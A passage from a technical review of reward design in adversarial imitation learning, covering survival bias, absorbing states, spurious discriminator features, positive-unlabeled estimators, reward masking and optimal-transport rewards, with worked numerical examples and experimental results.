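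Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, reach a similar conclusion for an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and zero for any other. Just before the end of the task, the agent can take the final expert action and collect R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating yields γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). This is at least R whenever γ is above about 0.618, and nearly 50R at γ = 0.99.

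### Absorbing states

Both biases arise because ordinary implementations give zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Zero is the worst reward if all others are positive and the best if all others are negative. With γ = 0.99, the first 20 steps carry only 18% of the total weight in the occupancy measure, so an episode that ends after 20 steps omits the other 82%.

Kostrikov and colleagues filled the gap with an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. They marked it with an extra entry in the state vector, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 in all other states, and set the absorbing state's other entries to 0. They also extended the demonstrations with this absorbing state so the discriminator could learn a reward for having finished.

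In the mug example, suppose that D is 0.5 in the absorbing state. Under −log(1 − D), picking up the mug now has a return of 69.3, and hovering still has a return of 35.7. Under log D, picking up the mug has a return of −69.3, and knocking it off has a return of −72.5. Picking up the mug has the higher return in both cases, but only narrowly under log D, because the absorbing state is the same however the episode ended.

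Their experiments demonstrated the bias on two kinds of task. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, so a longer episode is usually a better one. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5, which made −log(1 − D) a constant payment of 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached an episode reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. (The standard set-up kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations, which handicaps cloning.)

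The other tasks used a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks. In Kuka-Reach the arm had to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible, and in Kuka-PushNext it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. An agent trained with −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state failed completely, while the full algorithm learned quickly. The two may have differed in more than the absorbing state, because the algorithm listed in the paper also uses the two-signed conversion. In a separate comparison, Kostrikov and colleagues kept AIRL's discriminator and varied only whether the agent learned a reward for the absorbing state. They argue from the results that the two-signed conversion also needs this learned reward.

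The fix has practical costs. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires a software wrapper around the environment. Jena and colleagues add that a wrapper may not be possible on a real robot, and that a single absorbing state does not separate good endings from bad ones. They tested this on five small grid worlds, with 1,000 expert runs as demonstrations and three random seeds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only on success. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends it, and the agent should open the red one first. In DistShift, both lava and the goal end it. The success rates were:

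| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, positive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

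The always-positive reward failed on every task, and its episodes ran to the time limit. A constant negative reward, with no imitation, solved Empty perfectly and scored 0.65 on DistShift. It never solved RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately.

The two-signed conversion came first or joint first on every task. Its lead over log D is less certain than the averages suggest, because results varied widely across only three seeds. The absorbing-state row comes from the researchers' own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which used a different training algorithm from the original. Their theoretical argument for the two-signed conversion assumes a discriminator that already recognises every expert action, so it does not cover early training, when Kostrikov and colleagues saw agents quit.

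### How episode length leaks the task

An environment's designer usually bases the rule for ending an episode on the task, so the rule carries information about the true reward that the demonstrations did not supply. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, an agent can solve the common test tasks CartPole and MountainCar by learning only the sign of the reward. CartPole ends when a balanced pole falls, so an agent given any positive reward learns to keep the pole balanced. In MountainCar, an agent given any negative reward learns to climb, because the episode ends when the car reaches the top of a hill.

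This can make a bad learned reward look good. If a designer tests −log(1 − D) only on walking tasks that end when the robot falls, high scores may reflect the stopping rule and not the discriminator. Two algorithms, or two implementations of the same algorithm, may also appear to differ in quality when only the sign of their rewards differs. *imitation* (2022), the paper that introduced the library, reports that variable episode lengths have confounded earlier evaluations.

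*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that test for this bias, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The true reward for every step is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well on EarlyTerm+ and badly on EarlyTerm−, and one biased towards short episodes does the reverse. Running both tasks is useful because a good score on only one could be due to the bias.

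Software can leak information about the task in other ways. *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022) lists three flags that popular environments pass to the training code. They mark the end of an episode, whether a time limit caused it, and, in some robotics tasks, success. Dsouza then removed the expert's half of the discriminator's training objective, so that the demonstrations had no influence and the reward became a similar negative number everywhere. With log D as the reward, this agent learned quickly on image-based grid and 3D mazes, while a version of GAIL trained on the demonstrations failed. The agent trained without demonstrations did not learn in a maze with lava, where ending the episode quickly can mean failure.

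These results come from a blog post and use three seeds per task. Several fixed constant rewards she tried did not work, and she could not fully explain why. The experiment still shows that success in a maze with one ending is weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything from the expert.

An absorbing state removes the bias towards one sign but does not stop the leak; according to the imitation library's documentation, it only lets different algorithms exploit the leak equally. The library recommends fixed-length episodes and by default blocks GAIL and AIRL from training on variable-length tasks. It doesn't apply this check to behavioural cloning or DAgger, which learn from individual steps and cannot use episode length. The documentation allows an exception when the stopping rule is trivial and the task is hard, as long as researchers disclose the rule. Its example is a robot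 hand that must solve a Rubik's cube without the robot falling over.

### What large comparisons of conversions found

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten combinations of simulated task and demonstration data. They varied dozens of other settings at random so that their comparison would not depend on a single configuration. In five of the ten combinations, episode lengths varied and longer episodes tended to be better. On those five, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the other conversions, but this advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added. They concluded that the bias toward longer episodes had driven much of the learning that looked like imitation.

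With the absorbing state added, log D − log(1 − D) did best on every task when the demonstrations came from trained agents, with log D only slightly behind, while −log(1 − D) did best when they came from humans.

They suspect this is because the conversions correspond to different divergences. The two-signed conversion minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence that becomes infinite if the agent visits even one state the expert never visits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which corresponds to −log(1 − D), has an upper limit. This limit may help when the agent cannot match the expert exactly, as was probably the case here, because the human demonstrators stopped when they chose and the agents had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The finding is tentative because the human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

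The scale of the reward also affected performance. Orsini and colleagues tested a fourth conversion, from FAIRL, which gives a reward of −x · e^x, where x = log D − log(1 − D). At D = 0.5 the reward is 0, but at D = 0.99 it is about −455. This conversion did much worse than the other three. Clipping extreme rewards improved it considerably but did little for the others.

More recent work searches for conversions automatically. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from the four conversions above and had a language model combine pairs of them into new formulas, written as program code. They trained a policy with each new formula on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, and kept the formulas whose policies ended up closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. The search evaluated 200 candidates in three hours.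 The winner, which they call Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), is

r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1].

Since sigmoid(x) equals D, this simplifies to D³/[D² + (1 − D)²], which always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.25 at D = 0.5 and falls almost to zero for behaviour that clearly isn't the expert's. At D = 0.12, which the researchers associate with nearly random behaviour, DAIL's reward is 0.002 per step, compared with 0.13 for −log(1 − D). They attribute DAIL's more stable training to this difference and to the limit on the reward's size.

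On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting conversions. It also did better than all four on two similar games, Asterix and Breakout. On five simulated robots it had the highest average score, though its median was slightly below AIRL's. DAIL beat GAIL under three of the five schemes tested for regularising the discriminator, such as penalising steep gradients.

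The robot results are cleaner evidence for DAIL than the game results, because every robot episode lasted 1,000 steps. Game episodes varied in length, and the researchers kept them that way because using a fixed length significantly reduced performance. They attribute the poor game scores of log D and AIRL to mostly negative rewards, which encouraged agents to end the game early. DAIL never gives a negative reward, so some of its lead over those two methods may come from the sign of its reward. GAIL's reward is also positive, so sign alone does not explain DAIL's lead over GAIL.

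DAIL makes it harder for an agent to get more reward by lingering than by finishing the task, but does not rule it out. In the mug example without an absorbing state, picking up the mug earns 4.6, while hovering forever earns 4.7 at D = 0.3 and only 1.2 at D = 0.2. The formula also has no supporting proof, because it does not correspond to any of the divergences that justify the older conversions.

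### Choosing a conversion

Fixed-length episodes are better where the task allows them, because the agent can't gain by changing the length. The designer can then choose a conversion based on how well it trains. The two-signed conversion is a sensible default for demonstrations from a trained agent or a script, and −log(1 − D) is worth trying first for human demonstrations. If training is unstable, a bounded reward such as DAIL's is a reasonable alternative.

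The recordings must also continue after the task is complete, to show what the agent should do once it reaches the goal. If they stop when the expert lifts the mug, the discriminator gets no examples of the expert holding it, and may give a lower reward for holding the mug than for hovering beside it. Dsouza notes that it can be unclear what an agent should do after reaching the goal in a fixed-length task.

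If episode lengths must vary, the choice depends on what can end an episode:

- If only success ends it, the reward should not be always positive. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes this problem in robot manipulation, where agents stay alive to collect reward and never finish. The remedy it describes, from a 2023 method, is to cap the learned reward and subtract its maximum, so that every step costs something.
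- If only failure ends it, as with a walking robot that falls, an always-negative reward is the dangerous choice.
- If both success and failure can end it, neither fixed sign is safe. The two-signed conversion has the best results on such tasks, but the designer should watch for early quitting while D is still low. An absorbing state helps to correct the sign bias, though a single one does not distinguish the two endings.

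In all three cases, the designer should also train two agents without demonstrations, holding D at 0.5 and using −log(1 − D) as the reward for one and log D for the other. Any true return these agents reach comes from the stopping rule, so only improvement beyond that return can count as evidence that the discriminator helped.

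## Discriminators that pick up irrelevant differences

All the conversions in the previous section reward the agent for raising D, so the reward depends on what D responds to. Any rule that separates the demonstrations from the agent's rollouts lowers the discriminator's loss, even if the rule has nothing to do with the task. There are many such rules for camera images, since the demonstrations may be brighter, come from a camera with different noise, or start with the objects in particular places. Features that separate the two data sets without showing how well anyone is doing the task are called *spurious*.

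In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found a discriminator that used an irrelevant feature. People controlled a simulated robot arm to record 100 demonstrations of lifting a red block, in a scene with two other blocks irrelevant to the task. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' 100 starting arrangements. The agent did much better when the researchers started its training episodes from those same arrangements, so that the starting positions no longer distinguished the demonstrations from the agent's episodes.

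### Two ways the reward goes wrong

If the agent can't change the spurious feature, its reward stays low whatever it does. A discriminator that identifies demonstrations by their lighting gives every agent frame a score D near 0, so the reward −log(1 − D) is near 0 whether the agent succeeds or fails. This gap between reward and result is not an exploit, but a stronger optimiser will not fix it.

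Żołna and colleagues tested the extreme case, a reward fixed at 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. Their agents could still learn something from this reward because they replayed the demonstrations during training. They reached about half the best method's score on plain lifting, but averaged less than 5 out of a possible 200 when the extra blocks were present. Partial success on an easy task is therefore poor evidence that a discriminator's reward reflects how well the agent performs the task.

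An agent that can change the spurious feature is rewarded for reproducing it. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, illustrate this with a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator guided by that classifier might film scenery with no animal in it. Likewise, if the demonstrators always left a spare block at the edge of the table, a robot could hack the reward by pushing the block there to raise D instead of doing the task.

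The evidence is stronger for the first result than for the second. The camera operator is a thought experiment, and Ovinnikov and Buhmann themselves say the link between spurious correlations and reward hacking needs firmer support.

### Why the problem grows as the agent improves

Suppose a robot must pick up a mug under a lamp. The expert holds the mug in 80% of frames, and the lamp is on in 90% of them. Early in training the agent holds the mug in 10% of its frames, and later in 80%. The lamp is on in half of the agent's frames throughout. If the two features are independent, a perfectly trained discriminator gives these values of D:

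| Frame | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the mug, lamp on | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Holding the mug, lamp off | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Not holding it, lamp on | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Not holding it, lamp off | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Early in training, picking up the mug raises D whether the lamp is on or off. Once the robot holds the mug as often as the expert does, D depends only on the lamp. If the robot can't reach the switch, the lamp only adds noise to the reward. If it can, it gets more reward by turning the lamp on, because −log(1 − D) is 1.03 per step with the lamp on and 0.18 with it off.

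Unlike the discriminator in this example, which makes no statistical error, a real one also overfits to its limited data. Designers can detect this by withholding some demonstrations from training. Żołna and colleagues withheld 25. Their standard discriminator eventually scored the training demonstrations near 1 and the withheld ones below 0.5, so it was classifying unseen expert behaviour as the agent's. This check can't reveal a difference from the agent's data that all the demonstrations share, such as brighter lighting.

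Stopping an episode once the agent appears to be succeeding is a partial remedy, because it keeps successes rare among the frames labelled as the agent's. Żołna and colleagues restarted an episode when the discriminator's output had exceeded the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This was enough on simple tasks but not on harder ones.

### Treating rollouts as a mixture

In ordinary GAIL training, every agent frame is a negative example, even when the agent has just completed the task. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that this forces the discriminator to rely on irrelevant features. They instead treat the demonstrations as known successes and the rollouts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

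Let p be the demonstrations, u the rollouts and n the failures among the rollouts. The *class prior* η is the share of successes in the rollouts. R¹ is the average loss from labelling data as successes, and R⁰ is the average loss from labelling the same data as failures.

1. With known failures, the discriminator would minimise ηR¹(p) + (1 − η)R⁰(n).
2. Rollouts are a mixture, so R⁰(u) = ηR⁰(p) + (1 − η)R⁰(n). This assumes that the agent's successes look like the demonstrations.
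3. Rearranging gives (1 − η)R⁰(n) = R⁰(u) − ηR⁰(p), which needs no labelled failures.
4. Substituting this into the first line gives ηR¹(p) + R⁰(u) − ηR⁰(p).
5. The last two terms stand for a loss on failures, which can't be negative. On limited data, however, a neural network can push their estimate below zero by scoring all demonstrations high and all rollouts low. The *non-negative risk estimator*, which Xu and Denil take from earlier work by Kiryo and colleagues, therefore sets a floor:

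R̃ = ηR¹(p) + max(−β, R⁰(u) − ηR⁰(p)).

The allowance β ≥ 0 tolerates some noise in small batches of data.

The assumption in the second step fails if the demonstrations have different lighting, because then even a perfect rollout doesn't look like a demonstration. The floor still limits the damage, as an example shows. Let half the rollouts be successes, so η = 0.5, and let the lamp be on in every demonstration and off in every rollout. A mug discriminator scores 0.9 for demonstrations and successful rollouts and 0.1 for failures. A lamp discriminator scores 0.9 for demonstrations and 0.1 for all rollouts. With the usual logarithmic loss and β = 0:

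| Quantity | Mug | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| R¹(p) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| R⁰(p) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| R⁰(u) | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| R⁰(u) − ηR⁰(p) | 0.05 | −1.05 |
| Ordinary GAIL loss, R¹(p) + R⁰(u) | 1.31 | 0.21 |
| Estimator without the floor | 0.11 | −0.99 |
| Estimator with the floor | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The lamp discriminator's ordinary loss is 1.10 lower, and the estimator without the floor preserves that advantage. The floor cuts it to about 0.05. When the difference R⁰(u) − ηR⁰(p) falls below −β, the algorithm also takes a step that raises it, which increases the scores for rollouts and lowers those for demonstrations. If the lamp discriminator keeps scoring demonstrations at 0.9, its score for rollouts must rise from 0.1 to about 0.68 before normal training resumes.

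That prevents a reward near zero but doesn't ensure that successful rollouts get the high scores. Xu and Denil acknowledge that their objective only encourages some proportion of the rollouts to count as positive. The network determines which rollouts those are.

The class prior also changes during training, but Xu and Denil keep it fixed. With the mug discriminator, which is always right, and η left at 0.5, the difference is −0.83 when only 10% of rollouts are successes, so the training rule raises the scores of failures. When 90% are successes, the difference is 0.93, and training can reduce it by lowering the scores of successes, as in ordinary GAIL.

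### Copying the objective correctly

If D is high for the expert, dividing the estimator by η and changing its sign gives the quantity to maximise:

E_p[log D] + min(β/η, (1/η) · E_u[log(1 − D)] − E_p[log(1 − D)]).

Here E_p is the average over the demonstrations and E_u is the average over the rollouts. This formula appears in the version Xu and Denil published in 2020 and agrees with the general estimator. Their 2019 preprint uses the legitimate convention that D is high for the agent, but its formula disagrees with the estimator because it swaps expert and agent inside the maximum and omits the minus signs that turn log-probabilities into losses. The general estimator and the 2020 version are therefore better starting points for an implementation.

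### What the experiments found

The 2020 paper tested three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker, an arm lifting a banana-shaped object, and an arm stacking one block on another. A trained policy supplied 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. The discriminators received images, while the policies received the true positions and joint angles. This setup isolates the quality of the reward, but a robot that relied on its cameras might do worse.

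All methods came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, GAIL without regularisation failed from the start, while the non-negative method came close to the expert and learned much faster than GAIL with heavy image augmentation. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The non-negative method peaked well above GAIL but did not fully solve the task.

The preprint claimed that relabelling the rollouts largely eliminates overfitting. The published version makes a weaker claim and reports that performance on the arm tasks eventually levelled off and declined.

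On held-out data from the lifting task with η = 0.5, the new discriminator classified all demonstrations as successes and rejected almost all failures. GAIL's discriminator also rejected the failures, but it accepted fewer of the held-out demonstrations as training went on.

Xu and Denil chose η by search, settling on 0.25 for the walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. The discriminator classified everything as failure when η was too low and as success when it was too high. Such a search requires scoring the resulting policies, which a designer without a true reward may not be able to do.

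An independent 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, which used measured states instead of images, gives the method qualified support. It outperformed all the other regularisers on the two tasks with human demonstrations. On the other tasks, *spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was among the best. A prior of 0.7 worked well on most tasks. The method worked best with a discriminator learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, so a designer who tries it at the usual rate may underrate it.

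### Switching off an unreliable reward model

Xu and Denil apply the same estimator to reward models trained on states with known rewards. The positive examples are these training states, both good and bad, and the unlabelled examples are the agent's states. D then estimates whether the reward model is reliable in a state, rather than whether the agent is succeeding. The mask keeps the predicted reward r(s) if D(s) > 0.5 and replaces it with 0 otherwise.

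Without the mask, agents found several exploits. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the object, moved its gripper out of the camera's view and kept receiving high predicted rewards. The stacking arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The mask reduced the reward to zero once the walker stopped, and suppressed it when the gripper left the view or the arm hid the objects.

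The researchers trained each reward model on 50 scored runs for the walker and lifting tasks, and 200 for stacking. On lifting, agents with the mask did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and on stacking they reached optimal performance. When the mask was trained with all rollouts as negatives, agents made early progress on both tasks and then got worse, because the mask's discriminator overfitted to the scored states. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models helped the walker at first, but the walker's performance soon got worse.

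In another lifting test, the researchers replaced the 5 cm cubes in the background with 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks, a change that a discriminator could easily detect. The masked reward model stayed close to optimal, and positive-unlabelled GAIL did better than ordinary GAIL.

The mask is safe only if no reward is negative. Otherwise an unreliable state can attract the agent, just as ending the episode early attracts it when the reward is log D. The mask may also block good solutions that look unlike anything in the scored data. That data must include poor behaviour, which expert demonstrations do not contain.

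### Frames that contain no task

Żołna and colleagues' own method, task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), uses two sets of frames instead of a class prior. The designer collects one set from the demonstrations and one from the agent, so that the sets differ only in irrelevant features. If the discriminator can tell these *constraining sets* apart with at least 50% accuracy, the algorithm subtracts the discriminator's usual objective on those frames, which trains the discriminator to ignore the difference.

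The first ten frames of every episode are usually enough, because neither the expert nor the agent has done anything yet. Frames from a random policy run in both settings worked about as well. TRAIL reached expert level on four tasks, including stacking and insertion, while ordinary GAIL failed. It also solved lifting when the researchers changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations.

TRAIL helps only with differences that the constraining sets contain. For example, a shadow that falls across the table halfway through every demonstration would not appear in the first ten frames. If the sets include frames that already show some progress, the discriminator would also learn to ignore part of the task. In the tests, any number of frames from 1 to 20 worked, and performance gradually worsened beyond that.

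### Limiting what the discriminator can use

Peng and colleagues proposed the *variational discriminator bottleneck* in 2018. It converts each observation into a noisy code and limits how much information the code can carry. The designer can set this limit without identifying the irrelevant features. A discriminator with less information should separate the two data sets less easily and so give the agent a more useful reward.

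A limit on how much information the discriminator can use does not control which information it uses. Whether the lamp is on takes at most one bit to encode, while the position of a mug takes many. If the lamp separates the data perfectly, a tight limit may discard the mug's position and keep the lamp's state. Żołna and colleagues similarly object to generic regularisation as a whole, arguing that a stronger limit can make matters worse when the spurious feature is easier to use than the relevant one. They tested spectral normalisation rather than the bottleneck. Spectral normalisation did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed when the scene contained extra blocks.

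A more direct way to limit the discriminator is to remove one of its inputs. Orsini and colleagues found that hiding the actions from the discriminator improved results with human demonstrations but usually worsened them with demonstrations from trained agents. They suspect it helped with human demonstrations because their agents had to make similar movements at a different speed from the people.

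### Using differences between demonstrators

If one demonstrator works with the lamp on and another with it off, the lamp does not reliably indicate expertise. *Causal invariance* methods use this variation to find features that identify the expert in every setting. Ovinnikov and Buhmann multiply the discriminator's raw score by a number w, fixed at 1, and measure how quickly the loss in each setting would change if w changed. They add the square of this rate of change to the training loss as a penalty. A feature that works equally well in every setting needs no rescaling, so its penalty is zero.

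For example, suppose the raw score is +1 with the lamp on and −1 with it off, and the lamp is on in half of the agent's frames. In a setting where the expert always has the lamp on, the slope is about −0.02, so the penalty is negligible. In a setting where the expert always has it off, the slope is 0.48 and the penalty is 0.23. A discriminator that ignores the lamp incurs no penalty from it. But if all the demonstrators keep the lamp on, the expert data gives no sign that the lamp is irrelevant.

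The experimental support is mixed. In a simple navigation task where the demonstrators took different routes, the penalised version outperformed the unpenalised one in only 16 of 32 comparisons, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit. On simulated walking and running robots, its average score was higher in all 16 comparisons, though scores often varied widely between runs. The robot tests did not add a known spurious feature, so the gains may come from regularisation in general. The paper has no tests on images.

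### Changing the images

Data augmentation alters training images at random, for instance in brightness, contrast or cropping, so that these properties no longer separate the two data sets. Żołna and colleagues compared the best scores, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. "GAIL" here includes their early-stopping rule:

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL | about 165 | about 115 |
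| Lifting | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With extra blocks in the scene, neither augmentation nor constraining sets worked alone. Changing the brightness does not hide where the blocks started, and the constraining sets did not stop the discriminator from overfitting to the images.

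Augmentation requires the designer to know which properties may differ. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino et al., 2025) avoids the need to list them by replacing each image with a map of changes in brightness. A pixel becomes +1 if the logarithm of its brightness has risen by at least a threshold since the previous frame, −1 if it has fallen by that much, and 0 otherwise. Doubling the brightness of the whole scene adds the same amount to both logarithms, so their difference stays the same. The method also shifts one of the two frames by a pixel, because stationary objects would otherwise vanish from the map.

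They tested this on simulated control tasks in which the agent's scene looked different from the expert's. The strongest alternative used augmentation to learn features that ignore appearance. Average scores over five seeds were:

| Mismatch | Brightness changes | Augmentation-based features |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 858 ± 108 | 441 ± 328 |
| Floor | 603 ± 271 | 123 ± 55 |
| Full | 898 ± 48 | 203 ± 78 |

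On tasks with a simulated robot hand, the new method scored 177 at hammering a nail under changed colours, compared with 118 for the baseline and 184 for the expert. At opening a door under changed lighting, it scored 111, compared with 150 for the baseline. The agents also received the true reward for success on these tasks, so the tasks test whether a learned reward helps, not whether it is sufficient on its own.

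The designer must still know the task well enough to be sure that colour and steady brightness are irrelevant. Ramazzina and colleagues note that the method is limited where appearance matters to the task. For example, a robot that must sort blocks by colour could lose the information it needs.

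## Choosing the ground cost in distance-based rewards

A discriminator learns which differences between agent and expert affect the reward, and it may pick irrelevant ones. With a distance-based reward, the designer makes that choice in advance by choosing the ground cost. Lighting, for example, can't affect the reward unless the cost includes it. However, the agent can differ from the expert without penalty in anything the cost leaves out, and with little penalty in anything given a small weight.

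### How a transport plan becomes a reward

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, reward every state in a run by matching the run to a demonstration. If the run has T states and the demonstration has T′, the calculation is:

1. Build a *cost matrix* C, whose entry C(t, t′) is the ground cost between the agent's state at step t and the expert's state at step t′.
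2. Find the cheapest transport plan Γ. Each agent state has a weight of 1/T to place, and each expert state has room for a weight of 1/T′.
3. Give the agent's step t the reward r_t = −Σ C(t, t′) · Γ(t, t′), summed over the expert's steps t′.

The rewards in a run add up to minus the total cost of the plan, so raising their sum brings the run closer to the demonstration.

Suppose a robot hand carries a block 1 metre along a table. The demonstration has five frames, in which the hand and the block are both at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 metre. The ground cost is

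|hand difference| + w · |block difference|,

where w is the weight on the block. An agent makes the same hand movement but leaves the block at 0. With w = 1, the cost matrix is:

| | Expert at 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's hand at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
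| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal plan is diagonal, matching each frame to the expert frame with the same hand position. Each frame has a weight of 0.2, so the five rewards are 0, −0.05, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.20, which total −0.5.

Limiting how many agent frames can match each expert state prevents an easy exploit. If every agent frame could match its nearest expert frame, an agent that never moved would match the first frame five times, for a total cost of 0. With the limit, four of its frames must match later expert frames, and its total cost is 1. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) tested removing the limit, and performance dropped significantly on three of six simulated tasks.

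### Three methods and their results

Luo and colleagues' method, *Optimal Transport Reward labelling* (OTR), adds rewards to a fixed collection of recorded runs. It uses the cosine distance between states as the ground cost and labels a million steps in about a minute. A standard offline algorithm then trains a policy on the labelled runs, without further contact with the environment. On nine datasets from simulated walking, hopping and running robots, OTR with one demonstration reached a total normalised score of 685.5, compared with 692.4 for training with the true rewards and 588.5 for the best of three competing imitation methods.

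Doing well on those datasets does not require a precise reward, though. Cloning only the best 10% of the runs scored 666.2. Luo and colleagues also tried a uniform plan, which matches every agent state equally to all expert states, making the reward just an average distance. Its scores add up to about 661, and much of the shortfall came from one dataset. OTR also fell further behind the true rewards with a different training algorithm, scoring 656.9 against 692.3.

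OTR can compute rewards only after a complete run. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL) computes each reward as the agent acts. Its greedy plan matches each new state-action pair to the closest expert pairs that are not yet fully matched. Suppose the expert's two states are at 1 and 4 on a line, and the agent visits 2 and then 0. The greedy plan matches 2 to 1, so 0 must be matched to 4, and the average distance is 2.5. The best plan matches 2 to 4 and 0 to 1, for an average distance of 1.5.

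A greedy plan is a valid transport plan, so its cost is never below the Wasserstein distance. A low greedy cost therefore guarantees a small distance, but a good run may score poorly because of the order in which it visited its states.

On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, PWIL reached an average score above 7,000 from a single demonstration. Dadashi and colleagues explain that earlier work considered the task solved at 5,000, but that a robot with that score only stands, while theirs runs. PWIL did better than Discriminator-Actor-Critic on four of the six tasks, equally well on one and worse on one.

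*Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) learns the ground cost instead of fixing it. A neural network converts each state-action pair into a feature vector, and the cost between two pairs is the cosine distance between their vectors. Training adjusts the network to increase the transport cost between agent and expert, and the policy to reduce it. The method, *Sinkhorn Imitation Learning* (SIL), performed about as well as GAIL and AIRL on most tasks. On Humanoid with 16 demonstrations, it scored 6,380, versus 4,396 for AIRL and 496 for GAIL, but with 32 demonstrations GAIL scored highest.

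When Papagiannis and Li replaced SIL's learned cost with a fixed cosine distance, the agents failed to learn. On the simulated walker, their returns were between −11 and 61, compared with more than 3,200 for the learned cost. They did not exploit the cosine distance, because they never made it small. It stayed near 0.5, while agents trained with the learned cost reached 0.15 or less. OTR succeeded with a fixed cosine distance, probably because it only had to rank existing runs, whereas SIL's agents had to find good behaviour from scratch. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

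### The exponential changes what the agent maximises

OTR and PWIL compute each step's reward by passing its transport cost through a decreasing exponential, which keeps the rewards in a convenient range. A typical formula is 5 · exp(−5d), where d is the average distance from the agent's state to the expert states it is matched with. The papers also include factors for the number of dimensions.

The exponential can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent matches the expert exactly in half its frames and is 1 unit away in the rest, while another is 0.3 away throughout. The second agent is closer to the expert on average (0.3 versus 0.5), but it earns only 1.12 per frame, while the first earns an average of 2.52. An agent can therefore gain by copying the easy part of a task exactly and giving up on the hard part, so a high learned return no longer implies a small Wasserstein distance.

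A flatter curve reduces this effect but may give a weaker training signal. Luo and colleagues tested one by reducing both of the formula's constants from 5 to 1. They describe OTR as insensitive to the change, although the score fell on all nine datasets and the total dropped from about 694 to 646.

The exponential also makes every reward positive, and SIL adds a constant with much the same effect. These rewards therefore have the same survival bias as −log(1 − D), which may explain some of the success on walking robots. Survival bias does not explain PWIL's result on the door-opening task, where the agents learned to open the door even though this ended the episode and delaying would have earned more reward.

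### Cheap differences are where exploits appear

Three imperfect agents attempt the block task:

- The *empty hand* copies the hand's movement and leaves the block at 0. It pays 0.5w.
- The *late carrier* carries the block but stays 5 cm behind the expert throughout. It pays 0.05(1 + w).
- The *pusher* shoves the block along with its forearm. The block is always in the right place, but the hand is 20 cm too far forward, so it pays 0.2.

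| w | Empty hand | Late carrier | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.053 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
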